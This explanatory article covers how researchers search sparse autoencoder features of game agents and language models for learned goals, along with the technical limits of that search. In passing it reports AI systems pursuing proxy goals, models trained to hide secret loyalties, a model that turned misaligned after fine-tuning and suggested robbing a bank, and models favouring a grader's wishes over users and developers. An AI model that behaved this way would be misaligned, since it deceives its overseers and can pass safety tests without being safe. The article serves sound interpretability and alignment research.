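# Searching a trained agent's sparse autoencoder features for its goals

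## What a goal feature is and why anyone searches for one

A goal feature is a pattern inside a trained neural network that tracks, or helps to set, what the network's behaviour aims at. Researchers look for these patterns with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small auxiliary networks that split a larger network's internal activity into thousands or millions of features, most of them inactive on any given input. They hope to learn what an agent pursues without relying only on its behaviour, which can be misleading, as it is in the simple video game CoinRun.

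In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a version where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network called the policy takes in the screen image and chooses each move, and training adjusts it towards moves that bring more reward. Reward is a number, here 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents mostly ignored it and carried on to the right-hand end.

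The reward was correct, since the agents received it only for reaching the coin, but they learned a goal closer to "move right". This is a proxy goal: a goal that matched the reward in training but differs from the intended one. The agents kept their skills and still jumped the obstacles and avoided the enemies. Langosco and colleagues therefore treat this as a different failure from an agent that gets stuck or flails about, and a potentially more dangerous one.

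The two goals led to the same place on every training level. A policy that seeks coins and a policy that runs right would make much the same moves and collect the same 10 points, so the reward did not favor either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of a network's parameters can both score well on the training data and still differ on new data. Which one training arrives at depends on the network's built-in biases and on chance, such as its random starting values. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more often.

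An agent can learn an unintended goal even if that goal and the intended one don't overlap perfectly in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small grid world where monsters attacked it and shields protected it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were around for nearly all of that time, so gathering shields was usually sensible. In 200-step episodes, the agent kept gathering shields after it had destroyed the monsters, when it could have been collecting apples. Shields never earned any reward in training, so the agent had the information it needed to separate the two goals, but the pressure to use that information was weak.

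Careful behavioural testing can reveal a lot. The CoinRun agents had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward, and Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies. The critic's estimate rose sharply at the end of the level, and the coin had no discernible effect on it. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 trials, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. So the critic had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

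But someone had to think of each rival goal before testing for it. Moving the coin exposes a policy that ignores coins, and opening the wall distinguishes "go to the wall" from "go right". Thinking of the rivals is manageable in a game with one coin and one wall, but a language model takes almost any text as input, and nobody can list in advance all the goals that might fit its training record. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) makes the related argument that SAEs are especially useful for discovering concepts researchers cannot already name, even if they are less effective for acting on concepts researchers can. Developers have shown some interest too. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety document for one of its language models, included for the first time evaluations from mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings.

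A search also presupposes that there is something stable to find, and the evidence for this is mixed. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, some on one goal and some on two in succession. They then let the agents choose between pairs of objects outside their training. One score per object was enough to predict which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage also survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked, so an agent can have a goal that one could not infer from its latest training. These results don't guarantee that the agent represents a goal internally. Shah and colleagues' definition requires only that one can view the behaviour as solving some task, and they note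 that the model need not represent a goal at all.

### Activations, features and superposition

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called its activation. The input might be one screen image for a game agent, or a token (a word or piece of a word) for a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) examines Llama 3 70B, a language model whose main activation has 8,192 numbers per token.

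The working assumption behind most of this research is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. An activation h is then roughly a sum,

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where each w is the direction of one concept and each f says how strongly that concept is present. A space of 8,192 dimensions has room for only 8,192 mutually perpendicular directions, and a large model plausibly needs many more concepts than that. Superposition is the arrangement that gets round the limit: the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

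Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, which is two concepts stored in a single number. The first concept adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1, so a positive result means the first is present and a negative result means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the number is zero, just as it is when neither is present. If each concept appears independently on one input in a hundred, both appear on one input in ten thousand. Superposition therefore causes few errors when concepts are rare and more when they occur together. Similarly, if three concepts are represented by directions in a plane 120 degrees apart, any one alone can be read perfectly, but all three at equal strength sum to zero.

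How far real networks work like this is less settled than the arithmetic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks but cautioned that it was very unclear what would generalise to real ones. If the idea holds, a single number in an activation will often respond to several unrelated concepts, so inspecting the numbers one at a time is a poor way to look for a goal. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions instead. It learns to rebuild each activation from a few active units out of a large set, its dictionary. Each unit is a feature with its own direction and its own strength on each input. These features are estimates of the network's concepts and may not match them one to one.

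### Steering and ablation

A feature that is active whenever a coin is on screen might drive the agent towards coins, or it might have no effect on what the agent does. Researchers use two interventions to find out which.

In steering, they add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation and let the rest of the network carry on from there:

h′ = h + αd

Here d is the feature's direction and α is the strength, positive to push towards what the feature stands for and negative to push away from it. A large enough push in almost any direction will break the network, so α has to be chosen carefully. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) steered a language model at every token and chose α separately for each feature so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent.

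Ablation removes the feature's contribution from the activation, h′ = h − f·d, where f is the feature's strength on that input, or sets the feature to its average f̄ over many inputs, h′ = h − (f − f̄)·d. Researchers then check which behaviour gets worse. In a variant, Demircan and colleagues replaced one layer's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and set one feature to zero before each of Llama's choices in a small reward-seeking game. The reconstruction is imperfect and could do damage by itself, so they repeated the procedure with an unrelated feature as a control.

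Steering tests whether pushing activations along a feature's direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on that direction. If a network can produce the same behaviour in several ways, steering with a feature may produce it even though ablating the feature does not remove it. Shi and colleagues arrange claims about features on six levels, from "some decoder can detect this in the activation" up to an explanation that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to, and they put steering and ablation on the fifth. A feature picked out by a ranking but not yet tested in either way is only a candidate feature.

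### Four things a goal-relevant feature may stand for

Researchers apply the language of goals to features of quite different sorts, and evidence for one sort does not carry over to another.

The most literal kind of goal feature represents a target object. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. The cheese had always been near the top-right corner in training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. They inspected a layer about halfway through the network by eye and found that 11 of its 128 channels (each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers) tracked the cheese's position. Replacing those channels' values with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the agent's most likely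 move at the key junction in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value often sent the agent to the matching spot in the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network presumably has other cheese-tracking machinery that the researchers did not find. They did not use an SAE, but people who search SAE features for targets hope to find similar representations.

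The search may also turn up nothing. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, retrained a CoinRun agent and added a second network to control when the agent requests help from an expert. Given the raw screen image, the second network requested help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. Given the agent's activations, it requested help more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%). Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent does not represent the coin. Their evidence is indirect, since nobody tried to read the coin's position from the activations. However, Langosco and colleagues' agents reached the moved coin more often than a policy blind to it would have by accident. If Trinh and colleagues are right, a search of that agent for a coin feature would find nothing, and that result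 would not reveal that the agent runs to the right.

A feature may instead represent an estimate of reward or value, meaning how well things are going or how much better they went than expected. Demircan and colleagues found features in Llama that rise and fall with temporal-difference error, the gap between the return a learner expected and what its latest step suggests. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small set of individual neurons with a similar role. Such a signal may not represent the agent's goal. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate peaked at the wall while the actor ran through it.

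Other features correspond to a disposition, or persona, with no particular target. Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad examples makes it behave badly almost everywhere. One copy of GPT-4o, trained on wrong car-maintenance advice, suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. They labelled the feature that most strongly controlled this behaviour "toxic persona". Steering the original model towards it produced malicious answers, and steering the misaligned copies away from it suppressed them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar control in four open-weight models, where steering an aligned model produced misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases. Such a feature is relevant to goals because it shapes what the model pursues on many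 prompts, though it does not represent a specific objective.

Last, a feature may represent a belief about what a grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, compare this with CoinRun because a model can learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards, and in training this looks the same as doing what its designers wanted. In one of their examples, a model was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. To measure this tendency, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents that gave the grader opposite preferences. They then compared how the copies behaved when another authority, such as the user or the developer, wanted the opposite of what the grader preferred. During one reinforcement-learning run at OpenAI, the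 model increasingly sided with the grader.

Their method uses behaviour rather than features, but it shows why people want to find a goal feature. A model that acts on what it thinks the grader wants may score well on safety evaluations for that reason, so a good score would not distinguish it from an aligned model.

### Three grades of discovery

Finding a goal feature can mean very different things depending on what the searchers knew when they began.

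Researchers often already know the behaviour and want to find its cause. Wang and colleagues' procedure starts with a model that misbehaves, a set of prompts that bring out the misbehaviour and a grader that scores it. Earlier researchers had discovered emergent misalignment by reading model outputs. The search gave a useful explanation of why the effects of training on insecure code or bad advice spread so far, but researchers could not have used it to discover that the model misbehaved.

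A harder test uses a planted objective, which researchers train into a model and hide from the people or programs searching for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit it. An automated investigator examines a model and submits ten guesses, which a second model checks against the planted behaviour. Because researchers know what was planted, they can measure how often a search method succeeds. But planting is artificial, and the success rate depends partly on how it is done. The *AuditBench* models were easier to audit when they had learned the behaviour from documents describing it than when they had learned it from example conversations.

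Some objectives are unforeseen, meaning that nobody, including the developers, planted or suspected them before the search. There is no known answer to check a finding against, so a convincing claim needs causal tests of the feature and a record of what people expected beforehand, which is harder to get. Shah and colleagues describe one goal that researchers came across without setting out to produce it. An agent that should have visited coloured spheres in the right order had learned to follow its companion, and it kept following even as the companion led it through the wrong order and it steadily lost reward. But researchers discovered this goal by watching the agent's behaviour, not by searching its features. CoinRun would not qualify either, because Langosco and colleagues moved the coin specifically to see whether the agent had learned a proxy. A "move right" feature found in such an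 agent now would explain a behaviour that is already known. It would count as unforeseen only if someone had found it before anyone saw the agent run past the coin.

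## Training the dictionary, and what it can miss

A search for a goal feature starts with a dictionary of features. To build one, researchers usually run the network on a large body of data, save its activations at one layer, and train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct those activations accurately while using few features for each. This training doesn't refer to goals, so the dictionary will include a goal feature only if that feature helps the autoencoder reconstruct activations accurately with few features.

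The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximate activation x̂:

z = σ(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

W and D are matrices of learned weights. Each column of D is one feature's direction, which researchers usually keep at length 1. The vector b is an offset close to the average activation, c raises or lowers each feature's reading, and the function σ sets most readings to zero. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a study of a network that designs molecules, each activation has 256 numbers and the dictionary has 1,024 features, so D has 256 rows and 1,024 columns.

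Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. S(z) measures how much of the dictionary is in use, and λ sets how strongly that use is penalised. Without the penalty, 1,024 directions in a 256-dimensional space could add up to the same activation in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. The penalty favours combinations of a few features, on the assumption that the network uses few concepts at a time.

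### How the encoder keeps features few

The basic method uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and makes S(z) the L1 norm, the sum of all the feature strengths. This penalises strong features more than weak ones and makes the encoder underestimate feature strengths, an effect researchers call shrinkage. Suppose only one feature is present, with true strength a, and the encoder outputs z. The loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at 0 if that is negative. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 5 comes out as 4.5, and a feature of strength 0.4 comes out as 0.

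Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues drop the sparsity penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, so k fixes the number of active features and the loss is just reconstruction error. Strong features keep their full strength, but a weak feature is lost whenever it falls outside the top k, however meaningful it is.

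TopK uses as many features on a simple input as on a complicated one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead limits the total number of features across a batch, so the number can vary between inputs. Suppose k = 2 and a batch has two inputs, one with readings of 5, 4 and 3 and the other with readings of 1, 0.3 and 0.1. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first and 1 and 0.3 from the second, whereas BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are 5, 4, 3 and 1. After training, researchers replace this selection with a fixed threshold, so that an input's features don't depend on what else is in the batch. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, estimates the threshold from the values kept during training.

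JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each feature its own learned threshold θ. Readings above θ pass through unchanged and the rest become zero, so with θ = 0.5, a reading of 5 stays at 5 and a reading of 0.4 becomes 0. The penalty is the L0 norm, which counts active features regardless of their strength. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) notes that the method separates deciding whether a feature is active from estimating how strong it is. Training is difficult because a count changes in jumps and provides no slope to follow, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an approximate slope.

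All of these methods judge a reconstruction by its squared error, which may be a poor measure of its effect on the network's behaviour. Apollo Research's *Identifying functionally important features with end-to-end sparse dictionary learning* argues that a feature can matter a lot for squared error and little for behaviour, or the reverse, so a dictionary may waste space on features that hardly affect what the network does. In end-to-end training, researchers put the reconstruction back into the network, run the remaining layers, and train the dictionary to reduce the difference between the network's original output probabilities and the new ones. In tests on two small language models, conventionally trained dictionaries needed more than twice as many active features per input as end-to-end ones to explain the same amount of performance.

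With plain end-to-end training, the reconstruction can produce the right output while changing the later layers' activations, and the learned directions varied from one random seed to another. Adding a penalty for errors in the later layers' activations fixed both problems but made training take longer.

End-to-end training should be better at capturing a goal that makes up only a small part of the activations but strongly affects the agent's next move, provided that the output depends on the goal in the training data. In CoinRun's original levels, the coin is always at the far right, so end-to-end training would do little better than the reward did at distinguishing coin-seeking from running right.

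### How a faint feature disappears

A dictionary can contain exactly the right directions and still fail to register a feature. The three directions 120 degrees apart that illustrated superposition also make the smallest example of this:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Suppose training has recovered these three directions perfectly, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder (tied weights), with ReLU and no offsets. Each feature's reading is then the dot product of its direction with the input, or zero if that is negative.

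When only the first concept is present, at strength 2, the input is 2d₁ = (2, 0) and the dot products are 2, −1 and −1. The code is (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is exact.

If we now add the second concept at strength 1, the input becomes 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.866). Its dot product is 1.5 with d₁, −0.75 + 0.75 = 0 with d₂, and −1.5 with d₃, so the code is (1.5, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (1.5, 0). The code's second entry is 0 even though the second concept was present at half the strength of the first. The code also understates the first concept, at 1.5 instead of 2.

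In general, if the first two concepts have strengths p and q, the reading for the second is q − p/2. The two directions point partly away from each other, so a strong first concept lowers the reading for the second, which vanishes whenever the second concept is at most half as strong as the first. This failure comes from computing the readings with a single matrix multiplication. The activation still contains the information. The correct code (2, 1, 0) is the only exact one that uses fewer than three features, and a slower procedure that searched for the best code for each input separately would find it.

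Untying the weights helps only with some combinations of concepts. An encoder that reads the second concept with the vector (0, 1.155) gets no interference from d₁ and gives the correct reading, 1. But the three directions sum to zero, so any vector that gives d₂ a reading of 1 must give d₁ and d₃ readings that add up to −1. If the reading for d₁ is 0, the reading for d₃ must be −1, so the second concept's reading falls to zero whenever the third concept is equally strong.

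In a goal search, d₁ might be something prominent, like the layout of a level or the subject of a text, and d₂ a weakly represented goal. The dictionary would contain the goal feature, but the feature would be zero on every input where the prominent concept was at least twice as strong. Someone who ranked features by their activity on those inputs would miss it, though they might find it on inputs where little else is active. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and two directions usually overlap far less than d₁ and d₂ do, but many features are active together, so small amounts of interference add up.

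### Layer, token position, size and data

Researchers have to choose which layer's activations to train the dictionary on. An early layer may come before the network has worked out a goal, and the final layers mostly choose the next token or move. Gao and colleagues took activations five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and three-quarters of the way through the smaller GPT-2, where they expected to find many features not yet specialised for predicting the next token.

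Some layers' activations are also harder to reconstruct than others. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and measured how much of the model's performance survived when they replaced its activations with reconstructions. Most of the performance survived in the first two layers, much less in layers 2 to 4, and progressively more in the deeper layers. Dictionaries for the residual stream, the running activation that each layer reads and adds to, did better than dictionaries for the outputs of attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. So finding no goal feature at one layer doesn't rule one out at another.

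The scaling of activations also affects how well the dictionary recovers features. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) studies a network's final matrix, which turns activations into a score for each possible output. If that matrix multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first adds 10,000 times as much to the loss as an equal error in the second. In a synthetic test with known features, undoing the scaling raised the average match between learned and true directions from 0.506 to 0.913. But when the features were generated in the scaled space, undoing the scaling lowered the match from 0.836 to 0.482. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which case applies.

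Token position raises a similar problem, because a standard dictionary describes one token or one game state at a time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, mostly read the last token of a text, since everything relevant comes before it. A study by He and colleagues, which looked for features for refusing requests, kept only the tokens of the model's reply. Those choices are sensible for a known behaviour, but a goal might be active only at the moment of decision, or might only be visible across several steps. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) distinguishes concepts found in a single position from those that need a sequence of positions, and uses the line of best play to look for the second kind. Gao and colleagues trained on passages of 64 tokens, which would be too short for anything that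 develops late in a long conversation.

A larger dictionary has room for rarer concepts, and Gao and colleagues found that most of their quality measures improved with size. They trained a dictionary with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. When they replaced the original activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. That is a large loss, and no search of the dictionary would find a goal represented in the missing part.

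Many features in a large dictionary can go dead, which also happens in dictionaries for game-playing networks. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures. They cut this to 7% in their largest dictionary by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by training dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed.

A dictionary may also split a broad concept across several features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a feature for words starting with L that doesn't activate on "lion" because a more specific "lion" feature activates instead. Researchers call this absorption. A broad goal feature could presumably also fail to activate in cases that a more specific feature covers. He et al. suspect that splitting and absorption make their 65,000-feature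 dictionaries for attention outputs less stable than their 16,000-feature ones.

The training data may matter most when the goal is rare. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were active on about one input in 16 and others on about one in 300,000, to imitate the long tail of feature frequencies in real models. The dictionaries had the right size and sparsity, and they explained 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of the four types of SAE recovered 7–9% of the true features and TopK recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200.

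If these results carry over to real networks, a dictionary will miss a goal that is active only in unusual circumstances, unless its training data includes many examples of them. The exact percentages may not transfer, because real features are correlated and the artificial ones were independent, but Korznikov and colleagues think a more realistic test would be harder.

Most public dictionaries for language models are trained on activations from pretraining-style text, because it is plentiful and varied. Even when studying instruction-tuned models, He and colleagues used educational web pages. Text that the model didn't write can be partly out of distribution for it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cho and colleagues, who found that training on text the model had generated made features more consistent between runs.

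For an agent, the natural alternative is to use its own trajectories, the states it passes through as it acts. These contain the situations in which a goal would be active, but they are limited to the agent's narrow experience. Suppose that in every training level of CoinRun the coin and the end wall come into view together. A feature pointing along the sum of their two directions can reconstruct both with one active feature instead of two, so sparsity favours merging them. The resulting "coin and wall" feature would not show which of the two the agent was after. Adding levels with the coin elsewhere would push the SAE to separate them, but as with behavioural tests, someone must first think of moving the coin. Some researchers choose data to suit the question and sort it by reward before training the dictionary.

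### Different seeds, different features

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists instability between random seeds among the main failure modes of SAEs, along with dead, duplicated, split and absorbed features. The seed sets the SAE's random starting weights. If an SAE found the network's true features, the seed should not matter much.

Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a partner in the other and counted it as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The dictionaries shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, a small language model, with 32,768 features each, and 30% on the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 features each. Across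 nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Agreement fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones. This complicates the choice of method, because TopK did best in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test, which didn't include L1 dictionaries.

Some of the unshared features are meaningful. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary was an unrelated one for fragments inside longer words. Someone who had trained only that other dictionary would have had no reason to think the citation feature existed.

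Gerasimov and colleagues report more reassuring results. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another dictionary about 75% of the time on average, though most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to surface details such as a string of letters. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided that region differently.

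This suggests that a strong, frequently active goal feature would probably appear regardless of the seed, though nobody in these studies was looking for goals. A weak or rare one is more likely to be missed, since less active features tend to be less stable across seeds. Training several dictionaries is an obvious precaution. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear, with no apparent loss in reconstruction. Someone searching for goals might prefer to keep the less stable features too, because a feature that appears in one run out of ten can still be worth testing.

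### Random dictionaries and unreliable benchmarks

Researchers often judge a dictionary by whether its features make sense to a reader. Korznikov and colleagues tested this criterion by training dictionaries with some of the weights frozen or constrained. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder weights at random values. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which limited them to an angle of about 37 degrees.

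The soft-frozen dictionaries came close to fully trained ones on the standard tests. In the interpretability test, one language model described a feature from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate it. Soft-frozen dictionaries scored 0.87 and trained ones 0.90. They scored 0.69 and 0.72, respectively, on whether a few features could identify a concept, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing one fact without changing related ones, such as making a model place Paris in Japan but still answer that Parisians speak French.

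The versions with completely fixed parts did worse. For one type of SAE, fixed random directions explained 58% of the variation in activations, against 85% for the trained dictionary and 79% for the soft-frozen one. So training does learn something, and 37 degrees gives the soft-frozen directions enough room to adapt. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. That criticism is serious for goal searches. A dictionary for a small model like Gemma-2-2B can have 73,728 features, so a searcher who reads all the descriptions will find some that mention goals or rewards, and a sensible description is weak evidence that the network uses the feature.

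Benchmarks don't settle which dictionary to search either. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs, and found that two of its measures fail basic checks. Both measure how removing features affects simple classifiers. At one setting, scores on both got worse as the SAE trained. In a synthetic test, a perfect dictionary, made from the true features, scored worse on one of the measures than 11 of 35 trained dictionaries.

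The remaining measures were noisier than people had assumed. Chanin trained four variants of the same SAE design with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants better than chance. Four of those 7 were simple reconstruction measures. A researcher who ran one of the weaker measures once and picked the top-scoring variant would mostly be picking a lucky seed. None of the six evaluations that Chanin audited involves an agent or a goal, so even a reliable score would be only indirect evidence of how useful a dictionary is for finding an agent's goals.

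### Should searchers use probes instead?

The most reliable measure in Chanin's audit came from a study by Kantamneni and colleagues, whose results were unfavorable to SAEs. They compared SAEs with probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on labelled activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. The baseline probes worked directly on a language model's activations. For the SAE version, they picked the features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and trained a classifier on those alone.

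Kantamneni and colleagues then asked whether a practitioner who could choose the best method for each task would gain from having SAE probes as an option. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new examples fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also gave no average improvement with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, though the researchers had expected SAEs to help in these harder conditions because a small set of meaningful features might keep a classifier from fitting noise. When the test examples came from a different distribution, such as another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones.

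*Position*, the paper that recommends SAEs for discovering unknowns, accepts these results and gives a reason for them. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a token than the original activation, and in practice contains less, so a classifier trained on the features is at a disadvantage. The paper also reviews Wu and colleagues' study of 500 concepts, in which prompting and fine-tuning both steered a model better than SAE features did. Results like these led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAE research a lower priority.

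*Position* replies that all these tasks start from a concept someone has already named, just as detecting basketball players requires a label for basketball players. It contrasts them with tasks where the goal is to find the concept, such as learning which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it. A researcher may know what "surprise" is without knowing that it predicts clicks. An SAE produces thousands of candidate concepts without any labels, which a probe can't do, and the researcher can then look for the ones that predict clicks.

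To test whether a CoinRun agent represents the coin, a researcher can label screens by whether a coin is visible and train a probe, which on the evidence so far is a better tool for this than a sparse autoencoder. But a researcher who doesn't know what goal the agent is pursuing has no labels to train a probe on, so it makes sense to search sparse autoencoder features instead.

But listing unknown concepts helps only if the right one is on the list, and Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test suggests that rare concepts often won't be. The comparison with simpler methods is also less one-sided than the reply implies. Kantamneni and colleagues tried SAEs on tasks closer to discovery, such as finding spurious patterns and labelling errors in datasets. The SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods without SAEs then achieved similar results. However, those tasks began with a labelled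 dataset, which someone looking for an unsuspected goal wouldn't have.

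## Features tied to targets and events in game-playing and robot agents

Games and simulators suit this kind of search better than text does because the program running them records the true state at every step, such as where a coin is, which way the agent moved and whether it won. Researchers can check a feature against those facts instead of relying on a reader's impression of it.

### CoinRun before sparse autoencoders

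People were looking for meaningful directions in game-playing agents before SAEs came into use. In 2020, researchers trained a CoinRun agent for about 2 billion steps and analysed the third of its five convolutional layers. They applied non-negative matrix factorization to that layer's activations on a few thousand screens. Like an SAE, this method represents each activation as a sum of directions, but it uses fewer directions than the activation has dimensions. The researchers labelled each direction by hand after looking at the image patches where it was strongest, and found directions for coins, buzzsaws, enemies and the ends of platforms.

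They then used attribution, a gradient-based estimate of how much each direction contributed to an output, to see which objects raised or lowered the agent's estimated chance of finishing the level. This estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin.

To test the labels, they edited the network's weights to remove its response to buzzsaws. The agent then lost 12.76% of levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while its losses to other hazards barely changed. When they made buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, it lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws that the analysis missed.

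Two researchers judged more features interpretable in agents trained on a greater variety of levels. On average, they rated 20% of the features interpretable when the agent had trained on 100 levels and 84% when it had trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess which kind of agent they were looking at.

This search found object detectors, including one for the coin, but no sign of the "move right" proxy goal that others later identified.

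The hand-made labels were also less reliable than they looked. One direction was labeled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and all of its strongest examples contained a buzzsaw, but during play it was often active on platforms with no buzzsaw nearby. A researcher has to check all of a feature's activity, including when it is weak, to catch this kind of error.

### Scoring a feature against the true state

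Researchers do this by running the agent for many episodes and saving its activations along with the true state at each step. They encode the activations with the dictionary and compare every feature with every fact they care about, such as "this square is a target" or "the agent will move left next". A feature usually counts as active when its strength is above zero. Three scores summarise the match:

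precision = (times the feature is active and the fact is true) / (times the feature is active)

recall = (times the feature is active and the fact is true) / (times the fact is true)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A feature with high precision and low recall is reliable when active but misses many cases. F1 combines the two and is closer to the lower one. A feature with 96.1% precision and 63.2% recall has an F1 of 76.2%, a little below their simple average of 79.7%. With 100% precision and 10% recall, F1 would be 18%.

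An F1 score is hard to judge without knowing how common the fact is. If a fact is true on a share b of the inputs, a feature that is always active has a precision of b and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2b/(1 + b). This baseline is 7.7% when 4 squares in 100 are targets and 67% when the fact is true on half the inputs, so a high F1 can come from a feature that carries no information about the fact.

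Researchers also need to check the best matches on new episodes, because a dictionary with thousands of features will contain some that fit a fact by chance. They then need to steer or ablate the matched features while the agent plays, because a high F1 score shows only that a feature and a fact occur together.

### Sokoban: a plan that was already visible

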